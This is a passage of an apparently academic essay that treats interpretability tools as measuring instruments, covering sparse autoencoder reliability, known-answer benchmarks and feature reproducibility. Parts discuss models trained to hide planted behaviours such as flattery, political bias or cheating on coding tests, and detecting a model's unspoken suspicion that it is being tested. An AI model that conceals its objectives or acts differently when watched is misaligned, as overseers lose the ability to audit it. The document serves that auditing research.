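These explanations conflict in more than their level of detail, because Méloux and colleagues compared only accounts of the same behaviour that simplified the network in the same way. In laboratory terms, this is definitional uncertainty. Every explanation scored perfectly, so a better search could not have identified the right one, though a stricter definition of "the circuit" might have. Networks this small are weak evidence about how many rival explanations a large language model allows. How much the rivals matter depends on the use, and the researchers accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a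 unique explanation.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the equivalent of a chemist's blank, a sample with none of the substance of interest. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Across a wide range of model sizes in Pythia, a family of open models, these SAEs often scored about as well as SAEs for trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well automatic labels fitted the latents. This may be because a random network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, which would make its latents look sensible.

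Trained models may still contain learned features that random ones lack. Average scores may not show a difference in how abstract the latents are, which Heap and colleagues recommend measuring directly. But a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise the general problem as "Validation is not identification." By validation they mean a good score on some test, such as how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The ISO sense is stricter, since a laboratory could hardly validate a method without specifying what it measures. Identification depends on the assumptions under which the score supports only one explanation. For instance, a researcher who attributes a behaviour to an SAE latent assumes that the dictionary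 has recovered the model's own features and that those features do not break down further. Leask and colleagues' results count against both assumptions. Lin and Liu add that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. They chose the papers deliberately and used a single coder, so the counts do not show how common the practice is. Their second audit, of 30 papers, is more seriously flawed because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions would not appear even if the paper had one. The argument does not depend on these counts, and the proposed remedy would take little work. Authors would name their assumptions,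 test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false.

### When readings can determine the target

A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible answer. Reynolds (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation*, gives a general criterion. If $R(x)$ is the reading from a system in state $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ is the target, then the reading identifies the target exactly when, for all the states under consideration,

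$$R(x) = R(x') \quad \text{implies} \quad \varphi(x) = \varphi(x').$$

Two states with the same reading must also have the same target value. Nitrogen content fails this test for protein because two foods can contain the same amount of nitrogen but different amounts of protein. To calculate protein from nitrogen, a chemist also needs information about the type of food. Reynolds argues that researchers should declare the target before choosing how to estimate it. Even with complete access to a model's weights and activations, researchers still have to specify which property of them is of interest.

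Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show how activations can fail to identify concepts. Their example has two activation states, $u$ and $v$, which each occur half the time. On one account, concept $a$ accounts for three-quarters of inputs and concept $b$ for the rest. Concept $a$ produces $u$ two-thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise, while $b$ always produces $v$. The probability of $u$ is therefore

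$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

On a rival account, concepts $c$ and $d$ are equally common, $c$ always produces $u$, and $d$ always produces $v$. This fits the data just as well. But when a researcher observes $v$, the concept is equally likely to be $a$ or $b$ under the original account, and is certain to be $d$ under the rival. Recording more activations would not help her choose between the accounts.

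A researcher can rule out rival explanations of a network's activations only by assuming something about how concepts occur and how they produce activations. Squires and Ravikumar prove a general theorem about which pairs of assumptions are strong enough, and use it to rederive known guarantees for several methods, including dictionary learning. These guarantees apply to a network only if their assumptions are true of it, and a good fit to the data does not confirm that they are.

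Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further by deriving predictions that could turn out false. They assume that a model represents any text $x$ as an exact weighted sum of atomic features:

$$f(x) = Az(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are the directions of the features, and $z(x)$ lists their strengths. The assumptions are that at most $K$ features are active on any text, that the directions are different enough for the sum to determine the strengths, and that the features occur in every combination of $K$ with enough variation in their relative strengths. Only one dictionary of that size and sparsity then describes the representations exactly. No dictionary can describe them exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and a smaller dictionary sometimes needs at least $2K$.

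The coloured shapes do not satisfy these assumptions, because no shape is both blue and red. The theorem is therefore compatible with Leask and colleagues' example, and the dispute depends partly on how freely the features of real models combine.

Under some further conditions, a dictionary too small for all the atomic features should still recover the most common ones. Many features in small dictionaries should then persist in all larger ones, and broad features that split as the dictionary grows should return as it grows further. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features recovered with roughly 4,000 latents had matches at all five larger sizes, and some broad features disappeared and then returned. SAEs trained on different bodies of text shared between 26% and 59%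 of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation.

These results weaken the case against true features, because splitting over one range of dictionary sizes may be temporary. It is less clear that the persistent features are units the models use, since all the SAEs analyse human text and the regularities they share could come from the text. Heap and colleagues' blank would be a good control. If features persisted equally well in SAEs for random networks, persistence would be weak evidence of what a model has learned.

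### Declaring the target first

Researchers can also define a narrower target that does not depend on the model having natural units. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, does this for interventions such as activation patching, using the equation

$$\tilde{y} = Ax + w.$$

Here $x$ is the target, which the researcher declares in advance. In the simplest case it lists each component's effect on some score, such as how much more likely the model is to give one answer than another. Each row of $A$ records how much she changed each component in one experiment. The vector $\tilde{y}$ contains the measured changes in the score, averaged over prompts and divided by the overall size of the intervention, $\varepsilon$. The remainder $w$ is the difference between these values and the linear prediction.

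If she changes only attention heads 2 and 5, the linear part of the result is $a_2x_2 + a_5x_5$. One experiment gives only this sum, but several that change the two heads in different proportions let her solve for each head's effect.

Declaring $x$ can explain apparent disagreements between methods. Activation patching measures the effect of a finite change, while attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients, measures the rate of change for an infinitesimal one. In a small transformer, Erramilli used the gradient-based effects to predict the results of fairly large interventions, and the predictions accounted for about 82% of the variation. Multiplying them all by one fitted number raised this to 96%, so most of the disagreement was in scale.

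When the target is the gradient-based effect, the remainder for an experiment $a$ has a known upper limit:

$$|w| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|Da\|^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu$$

The first term accounts for the model's nonlinearity. $L$ limits how sharply the model's response can curve, and $\varepsilon Da$ is the change to its activations. The measured change in score already includes the error $\tau$, so dividing by a small $\varepsilon$ magnifies that error. An intervention can therefore be too large or too small to measure the target well. The last term, $\nu$, is the remaining sampling error.

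A voltmeter poses a similar problem because it can lower the voltage of the battery it is connected to. JCGM treats the undisturbed voltage as the measurand and calculates it from the resistances of the battery and the meter. The effect of disabling an attention head in a language model is harder to correct for, because later components may partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies with the input.

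Erramilli acknowledges that the equation does not determine which components to list or which prompts to average over, so the researcher must still choose them, and that a successful intervention does not show that the researcher understands the mechanism. The target is a method-defined measurand, like acid-extractable lead. Measuring it is enough to support a claim that changing one head by a stated amount makes refusals less likely on a stated set of prompts, but a claim that the model suspects it is being tested needs further evidence connecting the effect to suspicion.

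### Thermometers before temperature

Early thermometer makers did not have a settled definition of temperature either. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes their difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the temperature already, but they could measure it only with thermometers.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different pressures, so he preferred air. At about the same time, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was developing a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and physicists later used it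 to correct the air thermometer. Regnault was able to find out which instruments were better without that definition.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a similar test for instruments that learn from data. A measurement is stable if all admissible versions of the learning process give equivalent readings of the same thing. Two learned thermometers might both pass the usual accuracy tests but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. There would then be no good reason to think that either reliably measures temperature.

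To apply this test to SAEs, researchers have to decide beforehand which versions are admissible, as Regnault did when he expected mercury thermometers to agree whatever type of glass they were made from. A larger dictionary could be another instrument for the same quantity, or it could define a new one. If researchers treat every disagreement as a change of measurand, no SAE can fail the test.

Interpretability researchers can therefore improve their tools before they agree on what a feature is. Checking whether features persist across dictionary sizes is a test of Regnault's kind. Some tests may also point to a better quantity to measure, such as a subspace covering a group of directions instead of a single latent. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual latents can vary between training runs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

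Early thermometer users had checks that interpretability researchers often lack. They could feel large differences in heat, and they could test thermometers against melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures are nearly fixed. Nobody has a comparable sense of whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Comparing tools with each other also cannot reveal a mistake they all share, such as the one in the thought experiment about entropy.

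Behaviour is probably the nearest thing to a fixed point for measuring a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can remove the cues that make a scenario look like a test, keep the task as similar as possible, and count how often the model acts differently. If the latent's reading predicted those differences in new scenarios, it could help with a release decision even while researchers disagreed about what suspicion consists of inside a model.

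## Testing accuracy against models with known answers

A technician measures an instrument's bias by testing it on a sample whose true value is known. Ordinary language models cannot serve as such samples for interpretability tools, because nobody has a list of their features or circuits. Researchers therefore make test samples: artificial activations, small networks that run a known program, and language models trained to hide a particular behaviour. Clinical laboratories also use manufactured samples, and they check whether an instrument responds to them as it does to real ones.

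### How a laboratory finds bias

The most direct check uses a reference material, a sample whose value is known well enough to test an instrument against. The certified weight on the laboratory balance is an example of a reference material.

A technician can also "spike" a real sample by adding a known amount of the substance. She measures the sample before and after, and calculates

$$\text{recovery} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{reading after} - \text{reading before}}{\text{amount added}}.$$

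If adding 50 units raises the assay's reading from 40 to 85, the assay has detected 45 of them, a recovery of 90%.

Another option is to run patients' samples through both the assay and a more trustworthy reference method. *Comparability of four clinical laboratory measurement methods for GGT* reports such a comparison for an enzyme that doctors use to check the liver. The researchers measured 25 fresh serum samples with the reference method and with four commercial analysers, and fitted a line relating each analyser's results to the reference results. They used these lines to estimate each analyser's bias at 60 and 150 units per litre, two levels that matter for medical decisions. They allowed a bias of up to 11.1%, a limit based on how much the enzyme varies biologically.

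Reference materials can mislead because they are not fresh samples from patients. Quality programmes need enough identical material for up to several hundred laboratories, at concentrations typical of disease, so manufacturers usually process it. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* explains that routine assays can be sensitive to other substances in a sample, so the material has to be exchangeable with patients' samples, a property called commutability. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) explains that the same amount of the measurand gives the same response in a commutable material as in routine samples, across different measuring systems.

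Suppose two assays agree on patients' blood but differ by 30% on a reference material. The material is not commutable for that pair, and using it to adjust one assay would make patients' results worse. Linsinger and colleagues stress that commutability is not a universal property of a material, so the same material might suit another pair.

Disagreement between assays on a reference material proves little by itself, because the assays might differ just as much on patients' samples. In *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, three assays came within about 20% of a World Health Organization material's stated values, while the others differed from them by roughly 75–230%. A commutability study has to test patients' samples as well as the material to interpret such a result. Even in medicine, evidence of commutability is often missing. *Standardization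 in laboratory medicine* lists a reference material for the liver enzyme, made from animal tissue, as non-commutable, and marks several materials for other substances as "not proven".

### Artificial activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide something close to a reference material for SAEs. They generate artificial activations from 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation $a$ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a fixed offset:

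$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features. The program draws a random number for each feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few features common and most rare, with rates from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to occur together. The program then draws a strength for each active feature.

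Most of the features also belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, with four children per parent, so the trees contain 10,880 features in all. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. On average, 34 features are active in a sample.

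Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They deliberately made them too small because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

They scored recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. A matching procedure pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, and the MCC is the average similarity, with 1 meaning that every pair points the same way. The F1 score concerns when a latent is active. It treats the latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines precision, the share of its activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches:

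$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, peaking at an F1 of about 0.88. In this design, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages early latents to represent common, general features. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

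Matryoshka SAEs were nevertheless poor at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but were poor at recovering the features. They choose latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits what remains of the activation. Because 16,384 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, a latent for an absent feature may still fit part of the remainder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by changing the number of dimensions. When they used fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, the other SAEs reconstructed less well, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better while their MCC and F1 fell.

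Correlated features cause a similar problem. If two features often occur together, a small dictionary can blend them into one latent. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another artificial test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, in which three SAE designs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features.

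F1 counts any activation above zero as a detection, so it leaves out part of what a laboratory means by bias. SynthSAEBench's true feature strengths are known, so researchers could also compare each latent's activation with the true strength to calculate something like percentage recovery. A sparsity penalty that shrinks activations would show up as a recovery below 100%, even in a latent with perfect precision and recall. Known answers are also useful for testing SAE quality scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, in its audit of these scores.

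### Networks that run a known program

Artificial activations can test whether a tool finds features, but they don't come from a computation that the tool could trace. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short programs directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. One program calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. A researcher can check whether a circuit-finding tool identifies those two components.

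Tracr gives each variable a separate set of dimensions, and most of the weights are zero. A tool might be accurate on Tracr models and still fail on trained ones, just as a test that correctly measures a pure chemical in water might fail on blood.

To make more realistic samples, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new networks to implement known circuits. They paired each step of a program with a component of the network. During training, they replaced the component's activation with its activation on a different input, made the same swap in the program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. Unpaired components could still contribute to the computation, so they swapped those activations too and penalised any change in the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network. InterpBench has 86 such models, all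 small and each trained on a single task.

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison using circuits that people had worked out by hand had found little difference. The known answers made the difference clearer, but the way the networks were made may have lowered some methods' scores more than others', much as a non-commutable serum does. The researchers noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the strict training, and suggest this as a reason why some gradient-based methods did badly.

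The reference answers may not be exact either. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some components outside the intended circuits affected the output. They note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, so the check may be at fault. Even with better checks, researchers do not know which algorithm a naturally trained network learned, and if they force a network to learn a particular one, they have to worry about how the forcing affected it.

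### A transcoder that skipped a step

In 2026, researchers on a one-week project tested a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to the layer they read from and to all later layers. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

Each input is +1 or −1, and the answer is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The network has two MLP layers. The first has four neurons:

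$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so one of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 if they match. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

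The researchers trained the transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer and a sparsity penalty. When the penalty was strong enough, the transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Four first-layer latents worked as a lookup table, each detecting one of the four input combinations that make the answer true and writing the final answer directly. An attribution graph based on this transcoder would therefore lead straight from the inputs to the answer. In the real network, the second neuron computes the answer from the results of the first layer, and cutting that connection breaks the network. Transcoders that each imitated a single layer reconstructed the outputs equally well and did capture the second step.

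The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Once a first-layer latent is active, letting it write to later layers costs little. In the version the researchers used, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. If it writes with strength $w$ to each of $N$ layers, that length is

$$\sqrt{w^2 + \cdots + w^2} = w\sqrt{N},$$

whereas $N$ separate latents would cost about $Nw$. For nine layers, the shortcut costs $3w$ instead of $9w$. Nothing in the training objective rewards keeping the intermediate steps.

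The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced contributions to the model's top prediction on several dozen prompts. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers, but with single-layer transcoders it built up steadily across layers. Both patterns fit the theory. But the Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so they may have differed in other ways.

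One Gemma prompt was the text of the MIT software licence, cut off just before the word "sell". The single-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. They concede that nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer graph could be correct.

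One commenter thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature. They also pointed out that a single layer can compute the Boolean function, and asked whether the skipped step mattered. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network gets its answer. Another commenter cared about a wrong circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1.

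The equations show why that would be a good test. If $a=3$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, then $e=3$ and $i=2$, so the network signals "true" even though $c$ and $d$ match. Someone who knew about the second step could predict this mistake, but someone with only a table of the 16 ordinary cases would have no reason to expect it. The test could not catch every wrong circuit because, as one of the researchers answered, two different multiplication procedures can agree on all numbers. The shortcut is harmless for predicting the 16 outputs but disqualifying for checking whether a model carries out an intermediate calculation.

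### Finding planted behaviours

Safety researchers often want to know whether a tool would help someone discover a hidden problem in a large model. They test this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a specific fault or quirk. Auditors who don't know what the fault or quirk is then try to find it. In 2025, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an early exercise of this kind. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAEs were among the tools available, so the result does not isolate what the SAEs contributed.

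In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

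SAEs did help with some behaviours. In one set of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 14 or 15 of 16 with each of three other tools. In another case, the SAE pointed to the format of programming problems, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent did not follow it up properly. The success rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the tool.

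In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the tool alone. They trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others. When the models gave no explanations, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without a tool, 74.9% with an SAE, 73.3% with circuit tracing and 79.7% with the best gradient-based method. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked better than any tool that examined their internals.

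Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output distinguished the facts used in the rule from other facts. The SAE signals did no better than chance, so a weak auditor cannot be the whole explanation. However, both AuditBench and Pando used dictionaries trained before the researchers planted the behaviours. A dictionary trained on the altered model might do better, and a laboratory deciding whether to release a model could train one.

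### How far the results carry over

Szablewski and colleagues in effect ran part of a commutability study. They used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools could detect a quirk still varied widely by training method, and the methods ranked differently for different quirks. They also trained new models on the quirky models' outputs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the new ones. Szablewski and colleagues got little valid signal from SAEs and left them out of the main comparison, so these figures are for other tools.

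The study lacks a comparison with faults that arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones. It is also unclear whether planted behaviours are easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the usual training methods make them too easy to find, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that these methods damaged models in ways that may make the behaviours harder to find. They retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

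This weakens an argument that Zhong and colleagues make from their negative results, that tools which perform poorly in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in a real audit. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about InterpBench. The inference works if real models present at least all the difficulties that the test models do, but damage from training is a difficulty that a real model might not have.

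Spiking a real model's input avoids some of these problems. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. They used ordinary vision models, so only the input was artificial. Larger dictionaries matched people's annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes. A researcher could likewise add a test cue to a transcript and see whether the latent for suspicion responds. She could not calculate a percentage recovery, though, because she would not know how much suspicion the cue caused.

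Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "controlled lower-bound test". SAEs assume that features are directions that add together, and the artificial data is built to make this true. They argue that a design that fails even on this data is unlikely to work on a language model. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so the benchmark could still be harder than a real model in some respects. When the researchers varied several of these settings, Matryoshka SAEs generally still led on recovery and Matching Pursuit SAEs on reconstruction, so the ranking is better supported than any particular score.

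Some evidence also suggests that the ranking carries over to real language models, since Matryoshka SAEs do well and Matching Pursuit SAEs do badly on benchmarks that use them. But those benchmarks rely on indirect scores, so the agreement does not show commutability. A laboratory could reasonably use a poor result on SynthSAEBench to reject an SAE design before spending money on it. An F1 of 0.99 would justify trying the design on a real model, but the laboratory would still have to measure how often its latent for suspicion was wrong on real transcripts.

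## Reproducibility of dictionary features across training runs

When a laboratory measures how often its suspicion latent is wrong, it tests only one dictionary. Training the SAE again on the same model and text might produce a suspicion latent that responds to different transcripts, or no suspicion latent. Chemists have a similar worry when they replace an instrument or send a sample to another laboratory, so they measure precision under more than one set of conditions.

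### Three grades of precision

Precision is always relative to what JCGM calls "specified conditions". AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a French teaching page, lists three sets of conditions. Repeatability conditions keep everything the same over a short time, including the procedure, operator, instrument and location. Intermediate precision conditions keep the procedure and location the same over a longer period, but operators, calibrations and instruments may change. Reproducibility conditions involve different locations and operators. For a laboratory balance, the three sets could be ten weighings in a row, a month of weighings by three technicians, and weighings in three cities.

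Running a fixed dictionary twice on the same transcript tests only its repeatability, which is trivially perfect. Retraining the SAE with a new random seed is closer to testing intermediate precision, because the same team follows the same recipe but produces a new instrument. Another laboratory would probably also change the training text, dictionary size or architecture, so varying these is the nearest equivalent to testing reproducibility. The results are harder to interpret because, as with the coloured shapes, these changes may alter what is being measured as well as the instrument.

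A new seed can change an SAE's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, show that published studies differ in which of these they change. Most of the experiments below varied only the initial weights. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, acknowledge that a shared data order probably makes latents easier to match. A laboratory that repeated the whole process would probably see somewhat less agreement than these studies report.

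### When two latents count as the same

ISO (2019) describes how to estimate repeatability and reproducibility through an experiment involving several laboratories, for methods that return a single number. An SAE returns thousands of latents in an arbitrary order, so researchers first have to work out which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in another. They usually compare decoder vectors, the directions that latents add to the reconstruction, by cosine similarity:

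$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers commonly count 0.7 or more as a match. Chance rarely produces such a value. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that random directions in 512 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.035, ignoring the sign. But vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so two matching latents can still differ considerably.

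There are two common ways to pair latents across dictionaries. Best-match pairing matches each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so two latents can share a partner. One-to-one pairing, which SynthSAEBench's MCC also uses, gives every latent a different partner.

With more than two dictionaries, researchers can estimate how often a particular latent returns. They choose one dictionary as the anchor, train $N$ others, and count the number $X_i$ that contain a match for latent $i$. The estimated reappearance probability is

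$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}.$$

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, they shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

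Many of these "orphans" had good labels. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its label scored 0.85 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to punctuation marks. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a latent will appear again in another training run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a much higher mean reappearance probability, about 0.75, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared each anchor with the other 95. In one comparison of SAE designs, about half of the latents in a dictionary of this kind were stable (returning in at least 95% of runs), a tenth were unstable (returning in at most 5%), and the rest were in between.

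| Study | Model | Latents | What counted as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same one-to-one partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | As above | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Best decoder match at least 0.7 | Mean of about 0.75 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Best decoder match at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% stable |

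The mean reappearance probability is the average share of one dictionary's latents that have a match in another, so it is comparable to a percentage from a single pair. Averaging over more runs therefore does not explain the gap between 30% and 0.75.

Part of the gap probably comes from Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which requires a match between encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors. An encoder vector determines which activations a latent responds to. When Jedryszek and Crook applied both kinds of rule to one group of SAEs, about 50% of the working latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only about 35% met the stricter rule. One-to-one pairing matters much less. Paulo and Belrose found that best-match pairing gave nearly the same results, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

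The SAEs also differed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more latents active at once, and more overlap after longer training. But dictionary size does not have a consistent effect. In the GPT-2 layer that Gerasimov and colleagues studied most, the stable share stayed near 44% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, and in one Pythia layer it rose from 42% to 63%. Neither team repeated the other's setup, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

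The share of stable latents can depend heavily on how many are active. Lim and colleagues report that 64% of latents were stable in SAEs with 64 active latents, but only 3% were stable with 256, partly because most of the dictionary had stopped working. A laboratory therefore can't rely on a published figure and has to retrain its own SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the kind of control that Heap and colleagues used, training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of these SAEs' latents were stable over a wide range of matching thresholds, but their automatic labels could still score well. Agreement between seeds is therefore better evidence than a high-scoring label that an SAE has found something the model learned.

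### Unstable latents and the space they share

To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of them from the SAE's reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

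According to their labels, many unstable latents responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

A latent can matter for safety even if its average effect on ordinary text is small. A model may seldom suspect that it is being tested, so a latent that represents this suspicion could be rarely active, and rarely active latents tend to be less stable across training runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.51 between matched latents in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common. But frequency is only a rough guide to stability, since some of Paulo and Belrose's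 orphans were active quite often.

An unstable latent may also reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents from one run covered much the same part of activation space as those from another, even though few matched individually. They reproduced this in an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and their latents reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 all lay in one two-dimensional plane, and their latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE found the plane but divided it differently.

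The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. The shared space is also large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the unstable latents use, was about 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or 450 to 500. The reproducibility of the whole space is therefore weak evidence that the few directions related to suspicion are reproducible.

Training runs can disagree even when their dictionaries are accurate. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs recovered the true directions well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could fit the same feature, and different runs kept different ones. Runs may also all make the same mistake, such as the transcoder's shortcut, if the training objective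 favours it.

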